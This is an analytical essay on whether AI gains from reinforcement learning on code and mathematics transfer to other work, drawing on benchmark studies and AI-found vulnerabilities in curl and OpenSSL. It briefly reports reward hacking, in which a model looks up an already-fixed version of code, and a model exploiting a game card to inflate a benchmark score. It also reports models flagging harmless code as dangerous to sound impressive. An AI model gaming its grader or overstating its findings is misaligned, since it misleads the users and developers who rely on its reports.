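Developers have a practical reason to favour some fields. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive. This is easiest with automatically checkable tasks, where a program can mark the answer right or wrong, as it can for code with tests or a formal proof.

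1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A program grades each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm compares each grade with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on each attempt's "advantage",

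*A*_k = (*r*_k − *r̄*) / *s*

where *r*_k is the grade of attempt *k*, *r̄* is the average grade and *s* is the standard deviation of the grades. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A lone success in 64 attempts has an advantage of +7.9, so the model learns a great deal from it. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from.

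Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that a model can sometimes solve, each with a reliable grader. Mathematics problems are easy to prepare because they often require only an answer key. Programmers already write tests for their code, and these can serve as graders. A marketing plan has no comparable check, and two experts may disagree about whether it is good.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, describe how developers have since extended the method to other work. Specialist firms build imitations of office software and write tasks for them, usually for $200 to $2,000 per task. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such material over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks.

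Burnham thinks this investment in specialised data may be stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than Claude's uneven scores. A company would have less reason to buy spreadsheet exercises if training on mathematics problems also made its model better at using spreadsheets. But he notes that companies might buy varied tasks even if the training generalises very well. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. The founder's company sells training environments, so this view may reflect experience, commercial interest, or both.

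The way a task is graded can make a narrow gain even narrower. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task. In one example, a model told to fix a bug looks up a later version of the code that already has the fix. Training would then reinforce a trick that doesn't help with other tasks.

### Which measures of progress sped up

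If developers mostly improve the fields they train on, a new training method should speed up progress in those fields but not in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) allows a rough check. It covers four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

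Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the earlier data only, tested the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this.

On three of the measures, progress had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a later update, Epoch AI put the rates on the ECI at 14 points per year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best.

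All three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics. As Epoch points out, developers had targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures are also not fully independent, because the ECI includes the FrontierMath and mock-examination scores used in the mathematics index.

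WeirdML is a problem for a simple version of the contingent view, because it also consists of programming tasks. If training on code did not speed up progress on WeirdML, then skills may fail to transfer even within one field. Epoch suggests one reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits.

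The exception may also be due to chance. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change in the trend. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because its use expanded at about the same time that models began to reason at length before answering and developers let them use more computing power per answer.

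### Training in one field and testing in others

Researchers can measure transfer more directly by training separate copies of one model on different material and testing each copy on the same full range of tasks. They usually do this with small models whose parameters are public, because repeating the training of a leading commercial model would cost too much.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, July 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same set of mathematics problems. One version was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for its own correct answers. The other was trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.

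Both versions were trained on the same mathematics problems. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation. On conversation, instruction-following and similar tasks, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1% with imitation.

Reinforcement learning also raised the average score on four tests of coding, science, medicine and planning from 30.2% to 51.0% (the paper prints 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%). About two thirds of that gain came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The imitating version improved even more on that test. Some of this improvement may come from learning to answer in the form the test expects, which would be a much less interesting kind of transfer than learning to plan.

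Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of the training from the kind of reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts at a time, always with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering, a small model compared each answer with a reference. For open-ended chat, a "reward model" trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The table gives the results in per cent.

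| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training raised the coding score by 24 points, though the training material contained little or no programming. Training on chat and web questions raised it almost as much, so the gain is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics in particular. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3-4B had already learned a good deal of programming from its original training on text, and that any of these exercises made it use that knowledge better. This would also explain why 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code.

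In the last column, training with checked answers improved conversation, but far less than training on chat did. More material of the same kind did not help, since another model trained on 46 times as many web questions scored only 65.0%. Arena-Hard relies on an AI judge, which might favor the style that chat training produces, but the gap remained when Yin and colleagues used a version of the score that discounts length and formatting. Mathematics training also did not change the score in the science column.

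How far a skill transfers also depends on the fields compared. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in small Qwen3 and Llama models across six fields: mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. Training on tables improved performance on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the least transferable of the six.

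Their method rests on a simple approximation. Training on field *i* moves the model's parameters θ a small distance η in the direction that most reduces its error there, which is the opposite of the gradient *g*_i. The error *L*_j in another field then becomes

*L*_j(θ − η*g*_i) ≈ *L*_j(θ) − η(*g*_i · *g*_j)

If the gradients of the two fields point in similar directions, the product *g*_i · *g*_j is positive, and training on one field reduces the error in the other. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and nothing transfers, as in the contingent world. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, and training on one field increases the error in the other.

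Yang and colleagues tracked these directions during training and trained more on fields whose directions agreed with the rest. This raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other ways of choosing training material. The agreement between fields was small throughout, which is closer to the contingent picture than to the deep one, although noise in the estimates would also make the agreement look smaller than it was.

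Mathematics training carried over well to code in Yin and colleagues' study but only weakly to simulation in Yang and colleagues', so how well it transfers probably depends on what the model already knows, which tasks come next and how the training works. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers train them on much more varied material.

### Whether broad training creates transfer

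The main reply to the contingent view is based on that variety. Developers may work on each field separately and still end up with a model whose skills extend beyond those fields, because practice on enough different tasks favours methods that work on all of them. Training on varied text seems to have had this effect on GPT-3. Burnham writes that AI may have reached "a GPT-3 moment for RL", with models improving at everything at once, though he regards this as an unconfirmed possibility.

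In Yang and colleagues' study, training on all six fields together produced better results than training on any single field, even on tests from that field. Adding logic and tables to mathematics training therefore seems to have improved mathematics more than training on mathematics alone, although some of the advantage may come from having more tasks or less repetitive ones.

Training on one kind of task seems to help less with tasks that are less similar to it. Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, reported that training a model on simulated office tasks raised its score by 17.3 points on new tasks of the same kind. On three outside tests of software tool use, the gains were 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points. Because the company has an interest in showing that its product works broadly, the decline from 17.3 to 3.5 is more credible than the gains.

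Leading models also show some flexibility. Epoch AI tested them on MirrorCode, which requires models to rebuild large programs from scratch, and found that they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, though they must have seen much less code in the rare ones. But this is still programming, and programs are easy to check. It is less clear how well the training carries over to work that is hard to check.

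If the reply is right, how a developer trained a model affects how to interpret a surprising result. A jump in mathematics after training on mathematics alone is little evidence of progress in other fields, but gains in those fields are more likely if the jump followed a broad round of training.

### Testing models on something unusual

To test between the contingent and deep explanations, Burnham proposed finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models have not seen its questions or answers in training, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. If generally stronger models do better at a task that no developer worked on, that is evidence against the contingent explanation, while scores unrelated to general capability would be evidence against the deep one.

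He also named two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known "unusual" tests are not a fair sample. Release dates are a third obstacle, as they are for any correlation between benchmarks, so the test would work best on models of about the same age.

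Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close to what Burnham had in mind. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move, and Epoch keeps the game secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. Models have still improved at the puzzles. Burnham thinks it unlikely that developers trained them specifically on this game, so he takes the improvement as a sign that the models' reasoning is already quite flexible. But the game is well known, so models may have read a lot about it even without targeted practice.

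Epoch AI chose something more obscure for another test, a long card-based board game called Earthborne Rangers. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives and did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Epoch concluded that models were still "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of material they had learned from.

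The results changed within three months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than earlier models, partly by exploiting a card that bypasses many of the game's difficulties. Epoch's best human player had found the same trick. Epoch banned the card and now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. Some models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

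Such quick progress on an obscure game is hard to explain if every skill needs its own training. But the game became less obscure once Epoch published a benchmark based on it, and nobody outside the companies can rule out that one of them trained a model on similar games. This doubt is greater for ARC-AGI-3, a prominent test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The individual games may be new to a model, but a developer that wants a good score has good reason to train it on games of that type.

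## The view that one's own application is the best test

A company that builds its product on other firms' AI models can test each new model by putting it into the product, running it on real work and seeing whether the results improve. The firms that make the models cannot easily train for this test, because nobody outside the company has seen the tasks. The company also loses money if it misjudges the results. For these reasons, some founders trust such a test more than any published benchmark.

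Dean Valentine, in *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025), used a test of this kind to argue that AI had barely become more useful in over half a year. His company, ZeroPath, scans code for security flaws. Within a year, AI tools were finding such flaws in some of the most carefully checked software, so his field offers an unusual chance to compare a result that showed little progress with what happened next.

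### The test at ZeroPath

Valentine and three friends started ZeroPath in June 2024. Its product looks for vulnerabilities, flaws in a program that an attacker could use. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the engineers replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with it in parts of the scanner, scores on their internal benchmark rose so much that they began to approach the maximum. The new model also seemed to describe flaws better and judge their severity more sensibly.

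After that the gains nearly stopped. An update that users call Claude 3.6 helped a little, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped even less. None of the other new models made a significant difference to the internal benchmark or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. OpenAI's first reasoning models did worse than Claude 3.6 at the scanner's main job. The scanner had kept improving since August 2024, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering for that.

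At first he worried that his own product was at fault. Then he spoke to other founders in different industries who were backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor. Most of them said that new models with impressive benchmark scores performed unremarkably in their products too. He concluded that the published gains did not reflect "economic usefulness or generality".

Valentine thought that finding vulnerabilities was an especially good test of generality because no public benchmark covered the hard parts. Existing benchmarks tested models on isolated pieces of code or on a defined challenge in a small web application. A real scanner has to navigate more code than a model can read at once, work out what the application is meant to protect, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails.

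### Valentine's three explanations

Valentine first considered whether developers were cheating. They compete for investment, staff and prestige, and no court had ever punished one for training a model on the answers to a test. Almost every benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic reported with a new model had publicly available test questions. He guessed that cheating explained some of the gains but not all.

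Readers of the essay offered evidence that leaked test answers explained rather little of the improvement in scores. Kagi, a small search company, tests models on private questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on them and its predecessor 44%, so scores also rose where developers had probably not seen the answers. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company works hard to keep test answers out of its training data, but that it does tune its models towards well-known benchmarks, many of which had stopped predicting how useful a model would be.

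That admission fits Valentine's second explanation, that benchmarks had come to measure the wrong thing. He compared them with IQ tests. A person's score on abstract puzzles gives some indication of how well they will do at work, partly because people don't train for the puzzles, but developers do train models for benchmarks. Most benchmarks also resembled school exams, with short, self-contained questions, so they did not test whether a model could keep track of a long job. Valentine likened models to a man with no lasting memory who has to write everything down.

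Valentine's third explanation was that developers had trained models to sound impressive in conversation. ZeroPath's customers wanted to hear only about flaws in live services that an outsider could reach. Even when the engineers explained this fully, the models reported harmless code as dangerous. He suspected that pointing out a possible problem sounds cleverer than confirming that the code is fine.

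Judging AI progress by one's own application could hide a real improvement. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 functions, of which 20 contain a vulnerability. It detects 80% of the vulnerable ones and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. The customer then receives 16 real reports and about 200 false ones, so 7% of the reports are right. If a better model detects 90% of the vulnerabilities with the same false alarm rate, the share rises only to 8%. Halving the false alarms while leaving detection at 80% would raise it to 14%. A model could therefore become much better at understanding code while a security engineer still receives nearly the same number of false reports.

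### Other explanations for the flat result

People who replied to the essay offered several other reasons why a real improvement might not have shown up at ZeroPath.

The internal benchmark might have been too easy. Valentine had written that it began to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he published no scores. Near the top of a benchmark, even a large gain in capability adds only a few points. But saturation cannot fully explain the flat result, because his developers also noticed no improvement when they searched for new bugs, a task with no maximum score.

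The scaffold might have suited the old models better than the new ones. A company tunes its prompts and tools to the model it is using, which gives that model an advantage over any new one. One reader noted that METR had found that a substantially different scaffold worked best for OpenAI's reasoning models. Another developer of security scanners got the same disappointing results as Valentine, but could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or his team had failed to bring it out. His team had not yet seriously worked on prompts for them.

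Developers might also have put little effort into security because it brought in less money than general programming and because a model skilled at finding flaws could alarm governments. If so, Valentine's measurements were right, and his conclusion was partly right, since the gains had come mainly in the fields that developers worked on. A member of OpenAI's evaluation staff similarly conceded that progress had been narrow, but thought that Valentine had mistaken this for fake progress and that the evidence for large gains in mathematics and well-defined programming was overwhelming.

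Finally, the task might have been too long for any model of the time. One reader estimated that an expert would need at least a few days to learn an unfamiliar codebase, work out how someone might attack it and find an important flaw. Suppose the job has 20 steps and all of them must go right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the job less than once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 99% about 82%. An improvement from 70% to 80% is therefore large on a benchmark of single steps, but the model still almost never completes the job.

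These explanations predict different results from experiments that the company could have run:

| Explanation | What the engineers would observe if it were right |
|---|---|
| Developers trained on test answers | Scores rise on public benchmarks but not on private ones of the same kind |
| Models try to sound impressive | Newer models find more real flaws but raise as many false alarms |
| The internal benchmark was saturated | Newer models pull ahead on harder tasks |
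| The scaffold suited older models | Newer models pull ahead after engineers rebuild the scaffold |
| The prompts did not suit reasoning models | New prompts alone improve their results |
| Developers neglected security | Newer models stay flat in every company's scanner but improve in other fields |
| The tasks were too long | Newer models improve on single steps, and whole scans improve only later |

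The most useful experiment would try both models in both scaffolds. Write *S*(model, scaffold) for the number of real flaws found. In an invented example, the old model finds 40 flaws in the old scaffold and the new model finds 42. The old model finds 50 in a new scaffold, and the new model finds 70 there. Then

*S*(new, new) − *S*(old, old) = 2 + 10 + 18

The company finds 2 more flaws with the new model alone, 10 more with the new scaffold alone, and another 18 only when it uses both. An engineer who puts each new model into an existing product sees only the 2 extra flaws. That engineer would be right that the upgrade was useless for the product, but would underestimate what the model could do.

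Valentine's replies to readers ruled out the most pessimistic reading of his essay. He said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than its predecessor, and he softened the text because it had exaggerated the disappointment. He had not tested GPT-4.5, because it cost too much to use in the product. After Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, a reader asked whether his experience had changed. Someone, apparently Valentine himself, replied that it was completely different and that the newest models from OpenAI's Codex line were finding "crazy" vulnerabilities.

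### Flaws in curl and OpenSSL

By then ZeroPath's scanner had had its best-known success, in the program curl. Software of almost every kind, including the software in phones, cars and televisions, uses curl to transfer data over the internet. Curl has about 180,000 lines of code, and Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has reported in detail on the flaws that people find in it.

In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a list of more than 200 possible problems, produced mostly with ZeroPath's tool. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that he was surprised a new tool could find so much, because the curl team already ran half a dozen others and fixed everything they reported. The first list led to about 50 bug fixes. More lists followed, some from AISLE, another company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities.

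According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, ZeroPath and AISLE had together reported 809 possible issues, and the team had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120. Four days later, ZeroPath (2025) announced that its tool alone had found 170 verified issues. The company may have counted differently or included later scans. But its later account attributes the nearly 170 fixes to Rogers's work with ZeroPath "and other" AI scanners, so 170 is a poor measure of what ZeroPath's product achieved by itself.

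Most of the problems were small, familiar mistakes, such as mixed-up variables or memory that the program failed to release. Stenberg thought the tools found so many mainly because they could read all of the code. Older analysers usually have to build the program first, and curl has so many possible build combinations that no analyser had covered them all. He called the tools an evolution rather than a revolution, but conceded that he might be speaking too early.

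AISLE had an even more striking result with OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's statement that its system found all of them. Three had been in the code for more than 25 years, despite repeated audits, and OpenSSL accepted AISLE's proposed fixes for five. Schneier, a well-known security expert, reportedly advises AISLE, but OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits the company's researchers, in one case jointly with someone from another organisation.

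According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, AISLE found three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in September 2025 and five of the seven in April 2026, so its results did not come from a single lucky scan.

If Valentine's essay is read as claiming that AI had reached its limit in this field, these results contradict it. They do not show how much the models had improved, because ZeroPath and AISLE had also improved their own software over the same period. Companies also have an incentive to publicise long lists of discoveries and leave out the projects in which their tools found nothing.

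### Claude Mythos and one vulnerability in curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding vulnerabilities that it gave access only to selected organisations. Sceptics suspected a marketing stunt. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) called the latest models "extraordinarily capable" at finding vulnerabilities, though the company sells security products and was one of Anthropic's launch partners.

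A Mythos scan of curl's code seemed to offer an independent check. Someone with access to the model ran it, and on 6 May the curl team received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that the team agreed with only one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

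Sceptics who repeated the figure of one vulnerability often left out the earlier searches. During the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg himself pointed out that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a first tool finds 60, which are then fixed. A second tool that would have found 80 of the 100, including those 60, now finds only 20 and looks a third as good as the first.

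Prior scanning was only part of the explanation, because many vulnerabilities remained. By late May, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, counted twelve awaiting publication, a record for the project. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and were better than ever. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). One of the 18 came from the Mythos scan.

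The scan was therefore a single attempt by somebody outside the curl project rather than a thorough search, whatever the model could have done with more effort. Its report started from the assumption that flaws in the most heavily used code were unlikely, and Stenberg presumed that it included only findings the model rated as fairly certain. In the following weeks, many researchers with different tools and more time searched the same code for flaws the scan had missed.

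AISLE (2026) drew the opposite lesson. Its system had found six of the 18, while researchers using models from Anthropic and OpenAI found one each, and the company took this as evidence that good engineering beats a powerful model. That comparison has the same weakness, because it does not hold effort equal. AISLE also mentions that all six were reported by Joshua Rogers, who was by then on its team and had been the researcher behind ZeroPath's curl results in 2025. Both companies may owe some of their success to his knowledge of curl and his judgment about which findings are worth reporting.

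Results from other software favoured Mythos more. The Firefox team fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. XBOW, a company that tests software with automated attacks, found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at spotting likely vulnerabilities when given the source code, but preferred the much cheaper GPT-5.5 for most purposes. Firefox is larger than curl and has many more kinds of weak point, so it was probably a better place to look for a difference between models.

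Curl has continued to provide both kinds of evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent the team 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. He thought the reports were of high quality but that the service was far too quick to label bugs as vulnerabilities. Valentine had made a similar complaint in March 2025. The curl team had also become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability.

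By that point in 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. It had published only 188 in its entire history up to May. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one of the 81 was of high severity, the first since 2023, and that it led the team to bring forward its October release. He does not say who found it or how.

### Gains from models and gains from engineering

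We can't tell from curl or OpenSSL how much of the progress came from better models, because the models, scaffolds and researchers all changed together. Tests that hold the task fixed make this easier to judge. One such test is CyberGym, which uses vulnerabilities that people had already discovered in open-source software. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by the blogger Zvi, lists CyberGym scores of 22% for GPT-5, 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, all released within about six months of one another. The two Claude scores are the better comparison, because different companies may use different scaffolds and spend different amounts on each attempt.

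The security company Forescout tested a range of models in 2025 and again a year later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that 55% of them failed basic vulnerability research tasks in the first round and none did in the second. The two rounds probably included different mixtures of models, but a fall from 55% to zero is too large for that alone to explain.

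Newer models also need less help. According to Alden (2026), in *A flood of useful security reports*, Google's researchers in 2024 had to give models a lot of structure before they could find real problems, even in small benchmark tasks. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 was finding vulnerabilities in important open-source software with far less scaffolding. A company that compares models only inside its own elaborate product might miss this progress. If a new model can do what the scaffold used to do, the product's score hardly changes, but a newcomer can build a competing product much more quickly.

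Engineering still matters a great deal. Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, reported that when ZeroPath simply showed Claude Opus 4.6 single functions and asked whether they contained a vulnerability, the model found about 28.5% of the vulnerabilities. It also raised a massive number of false alarms and gave different answers from one run to the next. Walker argued that the software around the model, which is what ZeroPath sells, matters more than the model, but he expected that Mythos would probably bring a substantial improvement too.

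A test by PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, supports part of his argument. Frontier models found a certain flaw only some of the time. A smaller model running on a local computer found it every time, because a simple scaffold made it read the whole codebase file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it read the right file. The company could afford to have the smaller model read everything because it was cheap to run.

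Searching for a vulnerability and understanding it may therefore require different things. In spring 2026 AISLE gave eight models, most of them cheap, the relevant code for two vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, and hints about what to look for. All eight recognised the simpler one, but only one fully identified the other. Semgrep, another security company, then gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, among others, the right files without such hints, and none of them found either vulnerability. A good scaffold can supply the search and some of the hints, but even with hints, most of the models in AISLE's test lacked the understanding needed for the subtler flaw.

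On this evidence, models improved a lot between early 2025 and 2026, but how much users benefited depended on the scaffold. The easiest explanation for the long flat stretch at ZeroPath is that the tasks were slightly too hard and the scaffold suited the older models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed something similar in his own work. He thought the models of November 2025 were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder programming problems became solvable.

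### Pokémon and Humanity's Last Exam

One of the other signs Valentine had said he would watch was his own experience with an AI code editor. Researchers have since compared impressions of this kind with measured working time. Another was Claude Plays Pokémon, a public broadcast in which Claude tried to finish a children's video game from the 1990s. He liked it because a player has to remember things learned half an hour earlier. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further than earlier versions, but one viewer still thought it played far worse than his seven-year-old.

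The flat period was shorter here. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a version of the same game. A developer outside Google built the scaffold, which gave the model information from the game's memory as well as pictures of the screen. According to Google, the second complete run, with the finished scaffold, took about half as long as the first, during which the developer was still changing it. Pokémon has the same problem as ZeroPath's scanner, because much of the result depends on the software around the model. Models have also read many guides to the game, so finishing it is weaker evidence of planning and memory than it would be for a child who has never seen one.

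His boldest prediction was about Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. He was willing to bet that the first model to saturate it would still be unemployable as a software engineer. At the time, the best models could answer only a small part of it. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is not yet saturation.

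The bet already looks like a losing one, though nobody can settle it until a model gets there. OpenSSL has shipped repairs that AISLE's system wrote. Stenberg described a project, also in November 2026, in which AI agents rewrote all of curl in another programming language within a few weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. They turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000. He was not impressed, because curl's documentation and thousands of tests had given the agents a perfect specification, and his team had meanwhile made over 200 bug fixes that the copy lacked. Still, a programmer who could do only what those agents did would have no trouble finding paid work, although someone who insists that an employee must also decide what to build, listen to users and maintain the result for years could still side with Valentine.

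If he loses, that will not show that exam scores are a good guide to how well a model can do a job. Models improved at exams and programming during the same period, and developers worked hard on both. He was right that the models he was using could pass a difficult exam without being able to do a job.

### How much a flat result shows

Valentine's test was good evidence about which models to use in his scanner, and no public benchmark could have given him that evidence. It also showed that applications do not all improve at once when published scores rise.

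The flat result in his product was much weaker evidence about AI in general. For the reasons his readers gave, a flat result in one product was fairly likely even if models were improving quickly. If its probability was 0.5 with fast general progress and 0.8 without, seeing it would lower a 50% estimate of fast progress to 38%. The other founders' stories add less evidence than they seem to, as with benchmarks that share a trend. The founders were using the same few models, probably in scaffolds with similar faults, and talking to one another. If six such stories counted as much as two independent ones, they would lower the 50% estimate to 28%, whereas six independent stories would lower it to 6%.

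Not every user had the same experience. A reader at a market research and consulting firm replied that in about six months AI had gone from a topic for a one-hour training course to something that could automate around half of the firm's work, for $50 per person per month. Both reports may have been accurate. The consultants mostly needed help finding and summarising public information, which the models of early 2025 could already do well, while ZeroPath needed a long chain of difficult judgements with very few false alarms.

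The later success of language models at finding vulnerabilities calls for the same caution. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, thinks this may be the software problem best suited to language models, because it follows known patterns and a program can quickly check whether a suspected flaw is real. Ptacek also observed that leading developers now publish results in this field when they release a model, so they have good reason to work on it. Anthropic, however, says it did not specifically train Mythos to find vulnerabilities and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the field Valentine chose as a test of generality has become one of the better examples of transfer, at least from one kind of work with code to another.

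## Whether gains in coding and mathematics reach other work

Transfer is less certain for work that has little to do with code or mathematics than for security research. Examples of such work include drawing a floor plan, editing an advertisement and advising a client on data protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree on whether recent gains in reasoning will extend to such work, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

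Experiments that train models on coding often measure gains only in coding. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points, but all six tested coding. Benchmarks of paid work can show more directly whether models that have become much better at code have also become better at other jobs, although they can't show why.

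### Three tests of paid work

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240 of them, covering 23 categories of work. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project (the median was 11.5) and charged an average of $633.

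Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects accepted is the "automation rate". The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. When nearly everything fails, two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The team also rechecked every piece of AI work that the judges had accepted, which is a better safeguard.

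In February 2026 Epoch AI compared the RLI with two other benchmarks. OpenAI built GDPval from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training, built APEX-Agents from the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The table follows Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

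| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240, mostly design, video and audio | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 1,320, mostly research and writing |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Written by experts, then made harder | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare the result with a professional's | An AI model checks a list of required facts | Experts compare the result with a professional's |
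| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74%, counting ties |

At the time, these tests supported nearly opposite conclusions about whether AI could do paid work outside programming. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed at most 2.5% of RLI projects (at a lower reasoning setting). Brand and Burnham attribute the low RLI scores partly to the length of the projects and partly to models' general weakness with images and sound. The second reason is probably more important, because the Center for AI Safety later found that models do no worse on longer RLI projects than on shorter ones.

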